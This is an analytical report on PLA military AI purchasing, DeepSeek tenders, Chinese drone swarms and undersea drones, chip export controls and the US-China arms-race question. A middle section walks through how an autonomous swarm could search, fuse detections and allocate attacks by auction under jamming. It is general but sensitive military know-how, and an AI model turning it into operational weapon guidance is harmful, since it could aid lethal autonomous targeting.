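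There is much less doubt about the deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of people. One request was for a system to collect video, audio, pictures and text in at least ten languages into a "fake sample library". Operators could then search the library, put one person's face on another's body and generate whole scenes with sound. Another unit wanted portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. The PLA also asked for four models to detect other people's fakes, and three sets of test data.

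The 9,000 include many mundane items that are not weapons. One security system was to have more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. Other units wanted software to search phones for signs of gambling or to predict tides and fog. Some of the monitoring seems to be aimed at the PLA's own personnel, which fits the Party's worries about loyalty.

Budgets were mostly small, and deadlines were often only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think many of the projects are experiments, and that the PLA does not expect much from any one of them. The PLA could learn quickly if it is trying hundreds of cheap prototypes and dropping the failures, but the records would look much the same if each unit were buying its own prototype with no plan for connecting them. Many requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which is odd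 if the PLA is looking for new ideas.

### Who gets the work

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, found 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organisations in the award notices for the same two years. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. Even if the PLA had paid the whole sum in 2024, it would have been less than 0.2 per cent of China's estimated military spending of $314 billion that year.

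Some of the 2,857 contracts counted as "AI-related" are probably for fairly ordinary computing. The definition is broad, covering data collection and processing as well as hardware that "may incorporate or enable" AI. The keywords for project titles include "data", "model" and "server", but a matching title did not qualify automatically. GPT-4.1-mini also assessed every notice, and a person decided when it disagreed with the keywords.

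McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, counting subsidiaries as part of their parent companies. Of these, 243 (72%) declared no state ownership.

| Repeat winners | Number | Value of priced awards | Average award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies declaring no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
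| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Companies without declared state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but state-owned companies received well over twice as much money. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won the most contracts of any organisation, 92, and the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group won 90. Only one company without declared state ownership, iFlytek Digital, won at least 20. It is closely linked to the speech-recognition company iFlytek. iFlytek Digital's contracts included a translation system and a decision support system.

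In *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), first published in The Diplomat and carried by QOSHE, the policy analyst Charles Sun writes that private firms, not the state's defence industry, "are doing most of the delivering". Private firms do win the most contracts, but more of the money goes to the state's defence industry, and a contract award doesn't show that the work was delivered. The "private" label is also uncertain, because McFaul and colleagues relied on companies' descriptions of themselves and think many of these companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

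Universities provide some of the clearest examples of military-civil fusion. In January 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a study of automated "kill webs", which would assign weapons during a sea battle and adjust as the fighting changed. Six days later the PLA announced that the university had won a contract to develop the idea, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. Bidding takes longer than six days, so the PLA and the university were presumably in contact before the study came out. The university also worked for the PLA on tracking fast-moving targets and designing underwater drones, according to a news report on Magzter.

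The number of awards is growing. McFaul and colleagues were missing notices from January to April 2023, so they compared May to December 2023 with the same months of 2024. Awards rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of about 20 per cent, although they report 16 per cent. The stated value rose by 12.5 per cent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million, so the growth in value came from more contracts rather than larger ones.

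PLA purchases of AI have probably grown a good deal since 2020, but we can't tell from these studies by how much. The 1,249 awards from May to December 2024 are more than three times the 343 AI contracts CSET found in its 2020 data. However, CSET's 2021 study counted equipment, while McFaul and colleagues counted a much wider range of goods and services, and nobody has recounted the 2020 records by the newer definition.

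### DeepSeek and other language models

The records for 2023 and 2024 end just before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for a cheap and capable reasoning model. Anyone can download its main models and run them on their own computers. This suits an army, which can use the models without sending its questions outside its own network.

PLA units soon began asking for DeepSeek by name. In October 2025, Reuters reported on its review of hundreds of research papers, patents and purchasing records. According to The Jerusalem Post, Reuters had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) counted dozens of DeepSeek tenders over six months and found that private companies won most of the contracts. Reuters could not verify all of the tenders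 Cheung and Lau had seen. Both counts are tiny compared with the roughly 25,000 notices that Cheung and Lau say the PLA's website carries every day.

The requests cover a wide range of work. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe one from August 2025 for a DeepSeek system that would translate, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Others called for DeepSeek to be used for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles or for "psychological attack". In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province requested it for a cyber range, a closed network on which soldiers practise attacks. The range's functions were to include "intelligent penetration".

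Two committees of the US House of Representatives described a very similar notice in November 2026, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). They dated it 10 July, but it had the same wording about "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". If both notices belong to one project, a tally of notices could easily count that project twice. The committees did not identify any real operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

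The committees did find signs of contact between the PLA and Zhipu, an AI company. People associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the PLA and the company, but they did not report what the visitors discussed. The PLA had also sought Zhipu's models for an office network in October 2024. If the committees are right, Paul Triolo's claim that China's most advanced AI companies have "little or no links" to the military is too strong, at least for Zhipu.

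There is less evidence of actual use. FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) relays a South China Morning Post report that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's models for various non-combat tasks. Cheung and Lau note that a senior designer at the state-owned institute behind two of China's naval fighters said his team used DeepSeek in its research. Recorded Future (2025), an American security company, judges only that the PLA has "likely" bought generative AI for intelligence work. The evidence that the PLA buys chatbots to summarise reports is much stronger than the evidence that it lets them choose targets.

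PLA researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek would be in combat. Supporters at the National University of Defense Technology like that it needs only modest computing power and think it could help with electronic warfare. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy say DeepSeek's R1 model is too big for small autonomous vehicles. They prefer the "more compact" V3, but warn that it reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. The full versions of both models are the same size, 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the academy may have had a smaller version in mind. Other evaluators complain of erratic delays and say the tests were too small to prove much.

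Simple arithmetic shows that some of the more impressive claims are implausible. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. At that rate, the planners would spend about 17 seconds on each scenario, and no headquarters plans a battle that way. The system may be fast, but the comparison doesn't measure the quality of its assessments.

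Research papers and patents are the other main public source, and they have similar weaknesses. In August 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 of them and found that Chinese military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). These documents are good evidence of what the researchers tried, but they don't show that military units have the systems, and academics everywhere have reasons to make their results sound useful.

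### What tenders leave out

The most important omission from the three CSET studies is classified contracts, which none of them could include. Probasco and colleagues also found no requests for major weapons, which China has traditionally bought directly from state-owned companies without open competition. If the PLA has an advanced targeting system like America's Maven, the main contract for it is probably not on a public website.

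The public records also give a distorted picture of the suppliers, because the PLA publishes requests partly to reach newcomers. Among repeat winners, companies without declared state ownership received about a quarter of the money. The priced awards averaged about $268 million a year, roughly a sixth of the $1.6 billion that CSET estimated for 2020. These companies would get about a quarter of the total if secret spending were divided in the same way as public spending, but only about 4 per cent if it all went to state-owned companies. The calculation is crude and mixes different years, but it shows how little the public records can establish about overall spending.

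The records also don't show whether a project succeeded. There were over 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards for the same two years, but the number of failed requests can't be worked out from these totals, because some awards may have gone unpublished and neither study matches individual requests to awards. In November 2024 the PLA asked for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but Reuters could not find out whether it got them.

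Shanxi 100 Trust, a company of 266 people in China's coal country, had clearance for secret projects and had won some of the PLA's largest DeepSeek contracts. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from military contracts for a year for submitting falsified documents in a bid, Sun reports. He takes this as evidence that suppliers can't meet the PLA's demand for AI. One falsified bid is not much evidence for that, and the PLA did catch it. But he is right to warn more broadly that the number of contracts is a poor measure of capability, since it includes contracts won by companies that exaggerated what they could deliver.

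The officers who wrote the notices probably described what they wanted without thinking much about foreign readers. A few notices might be deceptions, meant to make foreigners overestimate the PLA or look in the wrong place. But thousands of real companies spent time and money bidding on the notices, and it would be strange for the PLA to fool its own suppliers on that scale.

American records deserve the same caution. The US Army's agreement to buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software limits spending but isn't evidence that Maven picks the right targets. Unlike the Chinese systems, though, Maven has been used in a war, and journalists and members of Congress can at least ask what went wrong.

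### Better evidence

To judge what the PLA can do, researchers would need to follow particular systems from the purchase request to the unit that uses them. Sun suggests tracking repeat awards, military-related hiring and verified records of delivery. Repeat orders would be especially informative, because they would suggest that the PLA was satisfied with the prototype. Contracts for training, repairs and upgrades would also suggest that a system is in use, since few units pay to maintain software they have stopped using.

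For the system meant to control 80 aircraft, this would mean finding a contract award, then orders from several other units, and then an exercise in which dozens of aircraft flew together while someone jammed their communications. Public records could show the award and the orders if the PLA keeps publishing them. It may stop, since Beijing has already restricted foreign access to company registers, court records and academic databases. CSET could help by letting other researchers examine its copies of the requests that have disappeared.

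The exercise is harder to judge from outside, because state television would probably show only the flights that went well. The best evidence would be the PLA's test results, including how often the system failed and how many aircraft were lost as a result. Foreign intelligence agencies may have some of these results, but the public does not.

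## China's AI weapons and their limits

Purchasing records leave out most of China's major weapons, but the PLA displays many of them publicly. It has paraded drones and robots through Beijing, exhibited them at air shows and filmed them for state television. A parade shows that someone has built the vehicle, or at least its shell. A flight shows that the aircraft works in the air, while film of an exercise shows only the footage its editors selected. Sightings by foreign radars and satellites are harder to stage, but they show where a drone went, not whether a person was steering it.

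*Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, the US Department of War's latest annual report on the PLA, examined unmanned systems whose makers claimed they used AI to navigate and to coordinate with other machines. It found that people generally still had to program fixed targets in advance, pilot the vehicles remotely or give them a lot of other help. The AI features on offer at the November 2024 air show in Zhuhai were either promises about the future or modest functions for narrow tasks.

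The Pentagon published this report in December 2025, but it covers events only up to the start of that year, according to The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026). It therefore leaves out the September 2025 parade, and China has had almost two years to improve on what the analysts saw.

### Drones that fly with fighters

Several air forces want jet drones, often called loyal wingmen, that accompany a crewed fighter. The fighter's crew would give the drone a task, such as flying ahead with its radar on or attacking an air-defence battery, and the drone's software would do the flying. Keeping formation is easy for the software, but getting past an unexpected radar or fighting another aircraft is much harder, especially after the drone loses contact with the crew.

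At Zhuhai in 2024, China displayed a model of a two-seat J-20, its main stealth fighter, that would control accompanying drones. It displayed several of the drones at the 2025 parade in Beijing. *US, China race to build AI weapons*, an April 2026 New York Times report by Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, describes them as able to fly autonomously into battle alongside fighters, but trucks carried them in the parade. In November 2025 the air force released a film in which a GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, flew in formation with a J-20 and another crewed jet. The film is better evidence than the parade, but viewers couldn't tell how much of the flying the drone's own software did.

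China routinely uses other large drones. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin, March 4, 2026* (2026) describes a WZ-7 reconnaissance drone's flight in January 2026 over Pratas, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, and flights by the Wing Loong 2, which can carry weapons. The Pentagon considers the high-altitude WZ-9 semi-operational, and in December 2024 observers saw one operating occasionally from a South China Sea airbase.

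Deployment is the strongest public evidence that an aircraft works, but none of these flights required AI, since remote pilots have flown similar drones for decades. The Chinese drones with the best record of use therefore show the least sign of autonomy.

### Launchers and motherships

In 2020 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group released a video of a test in which small drones with folding wings shot out of a truck with 48 launch tubes and others dropped from a helicopter. At the Zhuhai airshow in 2024, exhibitors showed more truck-mounted launchers, as well as aircraft with compartments meant to release a swarm in flight.

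The largest of these motherships is the Jiutian, a jet-powered drone with a wingspan of about 25 metres. Chinese media have said it could release more than 100 small drones. State media reported its first flight in December 2025, which tested the aircraft but not a swarm.

The evidence about the software is thinner. In January 2026, state television showed a test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and reported that one soldier had supervised more than 200 drones. Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi’s parade* (2025) reports that Beijing SOUVI Information Technology has won PLA contracts for control software that could let one operator with little training steer a swarm. Two US officials told Frenkel and colleagues that China was developing systems for dozens of drones to coordinate attacks without human input, though these may not be ready for use.

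China's drone light shows, some with more than 10,000 aircraft, are not evidence of this ability. In a typical show, a central computer plans every path in advance, and the drones fly with good satellite navigation and no jamming.

### How a swarm can work without its operator

The PLA hasn't published its swarm software, but any country can use well-known methods from robotics research. Suppose a swarm is searching hilly country for missile launchers when jamming cuts it off from its operator and satellite navigation.

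Before launch, the operator loads each drone with a map, the boundaries of the search area, pictures of the targets and rules for what to do if it loses contact. In flight, each drone can estimate its position by measuring its own movements and matching its camera images to the map.

The drones may still be able to exchange short messages, because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance and they are closer to each other than to the jammer. If the next drone is 300 metres away and the jammer is 30 kilometres away, or 100 times as far, the jammer needs 10,000 times the power to match the drone's signal. Against a one-watt radio, that is 10 kilowatts. At 3 kilometres, the jammer needs only 100 watts. Better antennas and coding would change these figures, but a swarm's links are still most fragile close to a defended target, where the drones have the most to coordinate.

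To share out the search, each drone divides the map into squares and keeps a list of those already covered. It picks the nearest free square and sends this choice and its list to nearby drones. The drones relay these messages to one another, so the swarm doesn't need a central computer. If a drone crashes, its squares become free again after a while and nearby drones take them.

Suppose a drone then spots a shape that its software rates as 70 per cent likely to be a launcher. A second drone looks from the other side and also gets 70 per cent. If a launcher and a harmless truck were equally likely beforehand, and the two cameras' errors are unrelated, the combined odds that it is a launcher are 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent. One drone can follow the target while the rest keep searching. But a good decoy would fool both cameras in the same way, so the second look would add almost nothing.

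The drones can divide up their attacks by a kind of auction. Say drone A is two minutes from a launcher and three minutes from a radar, while drone B is three minutes from the launcher and nine from the radar. Each drone sends out a bid showing how much time it would save by attacking the launcher instead of the radar. A would save one minute and B six, so B gets the launcher, A gets the radar, and both arrive in three minutes. If A had taken the launcher because it was nearer, B would have needed nine minutes to reach the radar. When a drone is lost, the others run the auction again.

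If the jamming blocks even the short links, the drones can rely only on rules loaded before launch. If ten drones each picked one of ten targets at random, they would attack six or seven of the targets on average, because some drones would pick the same one. Giving each drone its own sector in advance avoids most of this duplication, but then the swarm can't adjust when the targets move.

No person takes part in these steps or can step in once the link is cut. The designers have to decide beforehand whether the drones will wait, go home or attack. An enemy can stop a swarm that waits just by jamming it, but a swarm that attacks is an autonomous weapon. China's promise to keep weapons under human control is therefore hardest to keep in the same conditions that make swarms attractive, and American commanders will face the same choice.

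### Robots on land and under water

In May 2024 Chinese soldiers brought remote-controlled robot dogs with rifles on their backs to an exercise in Cambodia. Larger four-legged "robot wolves" appeared in the 2025 parade, and McFaul and Bresnick found that PLA units have asked in tenders for robot dogs made by Unitree, a Chinese company with a large civilian business. This shows that the PLA wants walking robots and can buy them cheaply, but it is little evidence of how autonomous they are. Autonomy is harder on the ground than in the air because a robot has to deal with rubble, ditches and doors.

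Autonomy matters most under water. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a submerged drone may have to navigate alone for days. The 2025 parade included torpedo-shaped undersea drones nearly 20 metres long. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton has also identified drones around 40 metres long in commercial satellite images of the waters off Hainan, the island where China bases many of its submarines. The images are good evidence because China had not put these vessels on display, but they show only the hulls, not how well the drones can navigate on their own.

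Rear Admiral Mike Brookes, who heads US naval intelligence, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in March 2026 that China was linking submarines, aircraft, seabed sensors and unmanned craft into a single anti-submarine network, according to IANS's *China closing undersea gap, US warns*. The Commission's November 2026 report listed new underwater strike drones among China's capabilities but concluded that the PLA's most immediate aim was to make American submarines easier to detect, according to Gertz's *China advances undersea threat in targeting Taiwan*. Mike Kuiken, the Commission's vice-chair, told Axios that China tests relentlessly, repeats what works and quickly reworks what fails.

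This testimony comes from people who want the US Navy to get more money, though they would also know more than outsiders do. None of them described a Chinese drone finding an American submarine. Both naval officers at the March hearing said the ocean was not about to become transparent, and that they worried about a smaller American advantage in a few important areas.

### Too few good chips

AI weapons need chips both to train their models and to run them. Training a large model takes thousands of the most powerful processors for weeks, but running it takes far fewer. Software that recognises ships from a drone can run on a small, cheap board.

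In its November 2026 report, the Commission found that the PLA was trying to get Nvidia's most advanced chips for AI in weapons, command and logistics because Chinese chips had not caught up. The Italian news agency AGI reported in *Chip Nvidia, l’esercito cinese li cerca per le armi IA* (2026) that Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's Siyuan chips were still behind. UA.News adds that China is short of advanced memory and chip-making equipment, and has no equal to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

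PLA units have asked for American chips by name. McFaul and Bresnick describe a laboratory that wanted 16 Nvidia H100s, which American rules ban from sale to China, in May 2025 for work on infrared and electromagnetic modelling with two Chinese language models. In July 2024 another unit wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. They can't tell how much of this hardware the PLA uses, and many other tenders required Chinese technology.

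The requests show that some PLA units were willing to rely on American chips, although Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, had argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them.

But a laboratory can need very few chips. The larger of the laboratory's two models has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two of them could hold the model, and 16 could run eight copies. The Pentagon estimates that DeepSeek and its parent company stockpiled about 50,000 chips of the same generation. One successful smuggler could supply a laboratory that needs 16. *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (Pearson, 2026) reports that a House of Representatives committee described "sophisticated smuggling networks" in April 2026.

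Export controls can therefore do little to hinder a project of this size, but they can do more to slow the civilian companies that train China's best models, which the PLA then uses. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing those companies would also slow the PLA. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin, April 2, 2026* (2026) covers DeepSeek's reported trouble with training on Huawei's chips. That trouble suggests that the chip shortage does hold such companies back.

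Even Huawei's chips relied on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. According to the Pentagon, Huawei used shell companies to get about two million TSMC silicon dies for its Ascend 910B. AGI reports that Reuters has found computing projects in China worth more than $3 billion that run on restricted Nvidia chips.

Other Chinese companies rented computing power on American chips they couldn't buy. The rule that the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026 requires data centres anywhere in the world to get a licence before they give Chinese companies large amounts of this computing power. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The rule's effect depends on enforcement, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) reports that the department stalled for months before it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under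 investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

Rhodium Group, a research firm, has estimated how much enforcement matters. If Washington let Chinese firms rent computing power from the big American cloud companies, the United States would have seven times as much of it as Chinese firms in 2027. Strict enforcement, including an end to exports of Nvidia's H200, would raise that to 12 times. By 2030 the result depends heavily on China's own factories:

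| American computing power in 2030, as a multiple of China's | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting through American companies | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

These are forecasts for whole economies, and the PLA would presumably get priority in a shortage. They also cover only computing power. In its paper on China's open models, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission warned that chip controls do little to stop Chinese companies from gathering data as they use AI in factories. That data could help China build better robots even if it never catches up in computing power.

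### Data, testing and trust

Chinese experts have worried about scarce and badly organised data, vulnerable networks, weak testing and machines that commanders would not trust, according to a 2024 study by Sam Bresnick of CSET. He reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare, most of them written before ChatGPT appeared.

Some of this is out of date. Chinese language models are now close to the best American ones, and PLA units can run them on their own computers. The PLA's air force says it uses planning software in several kinds of mission. But the Pentagon found that in 2024 the PLA was still working out its theory and doctrine for intelligentised war.

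China still lacks combat data for its military AI, because the PLA has never fought with its current equipment or organisation. It studies the war in Ukraine closely, but that war has not involved naval combat against American carriers and submarines. Peacetime data is less of a problem. By the end of 2024 China had more than 500 satellites that could collect intelligence, which gives it a huge supply of pictures of American ships and bases.

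The PLA tries to fill the gap with war games and "blue forces", units that imitate American equipment and tactics in exercises. Software trained against a blue force learns to beat the Americans as the PLA imagines them. If real American pilots behave differently, the software could fail at the start of a war even after years of good results. American software trained on imagined Chinese tactics would have the same weakness.

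Corruption makes the PLA's test results harder to trust, because a supplier who can bribe a buyer may also be able to get a poor weapon through its trials. Li Shangfu ran the department that buys the PLA's weapons before he became defence minister. He lost the ministerial post in October 2023, and the Pentagon thinks the probable reason was corruption in weapons purchases. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general, who had run the same department before Li.

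The purges could improve this by making fraud riskier, or make it worse by frightening officers into hiding failures. The build-up has continued despite them, and according to Gertz, the Commission found in 2026 that Xi had more control over the armed forces than any leader since Mao Zedong. James Adams, head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in April 2026 that China's leaders were not yet confident the PLA was ready for a large operation against Taiwan. He was talking about the whole force rather than AI, but leaders with those doubts would probably be wary of its newest and least tested part.

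A commander who distrusts AI and checks its advice will be slower, but may also notice when the software has misidentified a fishing boat as a landing craft.

### Compared with the United States

Calling one country ahead in military AI as a whole makes little sense. Frenkel and colleagues point out that many of the programmes are still in development and their budgets are secret. A lead in chatbots also doesn't make up for a shortage of drones.

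After the 2025 parade, Pentagon officials concluded that their combat drone programme lagged behind China's, according to three officials who spoke to Frenkel and colleagues. The two American prototypes first flew in August and October 2025, and one was in production by the following March. The officials may have seen intelligence that justified their view. But they were also pressing companies to work faster, which gave them a reason to make the gap sound large, and a parade is weak evidence of which drones can fight.

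China's advantage in manufacturing is easier to document. The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimates that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024 and the United States $152 billion, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026). The consultancy adjusted for lower Chinese prices, and critics such as Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, consider the result inflated. Total American military spending is still far larger. The estimate covers all military equipment, so it shows that China can build weapons in quantity but doesn't measure how good their AI is.

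The United States is ahead in submarines, and the American officers at the March hearing agreed but warned about the future. Brookes thinks China may credibly challenge American dominance in the region by 2040. The two countries are closer in large undersea drones. The US Navy's main one, Boeing's Orca, arrived years late, while China has built several types.

Trump claims the United States leads China in general AI by at least a year. Estimates from earlier in 2026 put the lead at three to seven months, and the Pentagon found that Chinese language models had already narrowed the gap in 2024. The United States has a much clearer lead in computing power, and it has moved quickly to put models into use. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial chatbots to millions of its staff, to mixed reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s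 military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). The PLA's known purchases of DeepSeek are small and scattered by comparison, though it may have bought more in secret.

The largest American advantage is probably experience. Maven's users have had the chance to learn from their mistakes, some of them fatal, in a real war, but their enemy could not jam American networks as China could.

### What would settle the question

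The PLA's own results from trials under jamming would be the best evidence of how well a swarm works, but it would take many trials to estimate its failure rate with much confidence. A swarm that fails one time in ten would still have about a 4 per cent chance of completing 30 trials without a failure, so even 30 perfect trials would only suggest that the failure rate is below 10 per cent.

The PLA is unlikely to invite foreigners to such trials, but its recruitment notices and training articles sometimes include details such as the number of drone operators in a unit. If a unit with 200 drones trains only ten people to control them, it must be relying on software for most of the work, whereas 200 trained pilots would suggest that the swarm is mainly for show.

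An Australian MQ-28 drone, built by Boeing, destroyed a flying target with a missile in December 2025 while working with crewed aircraft. Video of a Chinese wingman drone doing the same would be stronger evidence of its combat ability than another formation flight, particularly if foreign radars had tracked the shot.

Outsiders could learn even more from China's exports. China has sold armed drones to at least ten countries, including Pakistan, the UAE and Ethiopia. If a customer used a Chinese swarm in a war, investigators could examine the wreckage to see which chips the drones carried, and survivors could describe how the swarm behaved under jamming. Export models are often simpler than a country's own, so this evidence would give a minimum estimate of the PLA's own capabilities.

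Researchers could use PLA tenders to judge whether Chinese chips have caught up with Nvidia's. If they have, PLA units should stop requesting Nvidia chips while continuing to start new AI projects. Units might also stop because Beijing ordered them to, so researchers would need to check whether the projects then ran late or shrank.

Undersea drones will be the hardest to judge. The decisive event would be a Chinese drone following an American submarine for hours without losing it, but China would not want to reveal how it did this, and the US Navy would not want to admit it happened.

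## Is it an arms race?

Two countries can buy many new weapons without being in an arms race, since each may be replacing old equipment or preparing to fight someone else. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a stricter definition. The countries must be rivals with roughly comparable forces, whose defence policies depend heavily on each other. Their military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of the rivalry rather than domestic factors. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race he expected more than 10 per cent, and sometimes 20 to 25.

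Paul Scharre (2021), of the Center for a New American Security, applied this definition to military AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* and concluded that there was no race. He accepted that China and the United States were arguably the kind of rivals the definition requires, but thought that spending on military AI clearly fell short. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre also objected that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon like a missile. He preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, but still thought it dangerous. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, agrees about the spending but keeps "arms race" as a metaphor for the wider contest over AI.

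Wallace defines an arms race by growth in total military spending, while Scharre's 0.7 per cent is AI's share of the Pentagon's budget. A small programme can double every year, but Scharre's argument still holds because even that would barely raise the total. Doubling a $5 billion programme would have added only 0.7 per cent to a $700 billion budget. To lift the Pentagon's growth from 5 per cent to 10, AI spending would have had to rise by $35 billion in one year, to eight times its level. In 2020 nobody was proposing an increase near that size.

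### The budgets since then

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that tests drones with American commandos. DAWG had $225.9 million in 2026, so its budget would have grown more than 240-fold. That increase alone would have raised total American military spending by about 5 per cent.

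The Pentagon's total budget also rose by more than 13 per cent in fiscal 2026, to $1 trillion, according to the Brennan Center. After inflation, that is close to Wallace's 10 per cent. The White House has requested $1.5 trillion for 2027, an increase of 42 per cent (*Fiscal Year 2027 Topline Fact Sheet*, 2026).

Congress has not agreed to it. Only $1 billion of DAWG's money was in the regular budget request (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The rest depended on a $350 billion reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). The Senate's own bill has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG (MeriTalk,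 *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*).

So the answer for the United States depends on whether one uses the White House's request or the Senate's bill. The request would be far above Wallace's threshold. The bill, at about $1,073 billion, is less than 2 per cent above the 2026 total of roughly $1,055 billion before adjusting for inflation, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same things. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls it the largest regular defence budget in American history in real terms, but puts it at 3.22 per cent of national output, well below the Cold War average. Autonomy is the exception, since even $3 billion would be 13 times what DAWG had in 2026.

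Wallace's definition requires both countries to speed up their spending, and there is little evidence on whether China has done so. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, which is faster than the rate Wallace treated as normal but slower than the rates in his arms races. The PLA publishes no total for its AI spending. The value of its public AI-related contracts rose by 12.5 per cent between 2023 and 2024, but those contracts are a tiny part of its spending. Some researchers think China spends about as much on military AI as the United States, according to *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), The Indian Express's version of a New York Times report by Frenkel and colleagues. Even if they are right, that doesn't show how fast China's spending is growing.

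Scharre's conclusion was therefore sound in 2021 but is much less secure now. American spending on autonomy has begun to grow from a small base at the pace of an arms race, and nobody outside China can say whether Chinese spending has done the same.

### What the West is building

Spending is only an indirect measure of an arms race, and the American record on delivering weapons is uneven. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, launched Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that the Pentagon had delivered hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Officials told MeriTalk that they had put thousands more on contract. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is classified and that the Pentagon has moved the whole programme to DAWG.

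A newer programme is buying much simpler drones in much larger numbers. In its opening round, planned for February to July 2026, 12 companies were to build 30,000 one-way attack drones at $5,000 each. In the last of its four rounds, five companies are to build 150,000 at $2,300 each, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. A pilot watching a video feed can steer a drone like this without AI, so counting these purchases as part of an American "AI build-up" could make it look bigger than it is.

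The jet drones that will fly with American fighters depend much more on software. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded contracts to Anduril for the YFQ-44A, or "Fury", and to General Atomics for the YFQ-42A. It wants 100 to 150 of these aircraft at first and 1,000 in the long run, according to Military Times' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026). *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the first Fury came off the line at Anduril's new Ohio factory on 27 July, and that General Atomics has begun building its aircraft. Earlier in July a Fury fired an inert missile at a simulated target, a much easier test than shooting down a real target, which Australia's MQ-28 has done. The Air Force says a human operator still decides whether to fire.

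Maven is the most mature of the American programmes. According to CSET's *Mutually Automated Destruction* (2026), the Pentagon has decided to make it a "program of record", which will give it a regular place in the budget rather than experimental funding. NATO bought its own version from Palantir in 2025.

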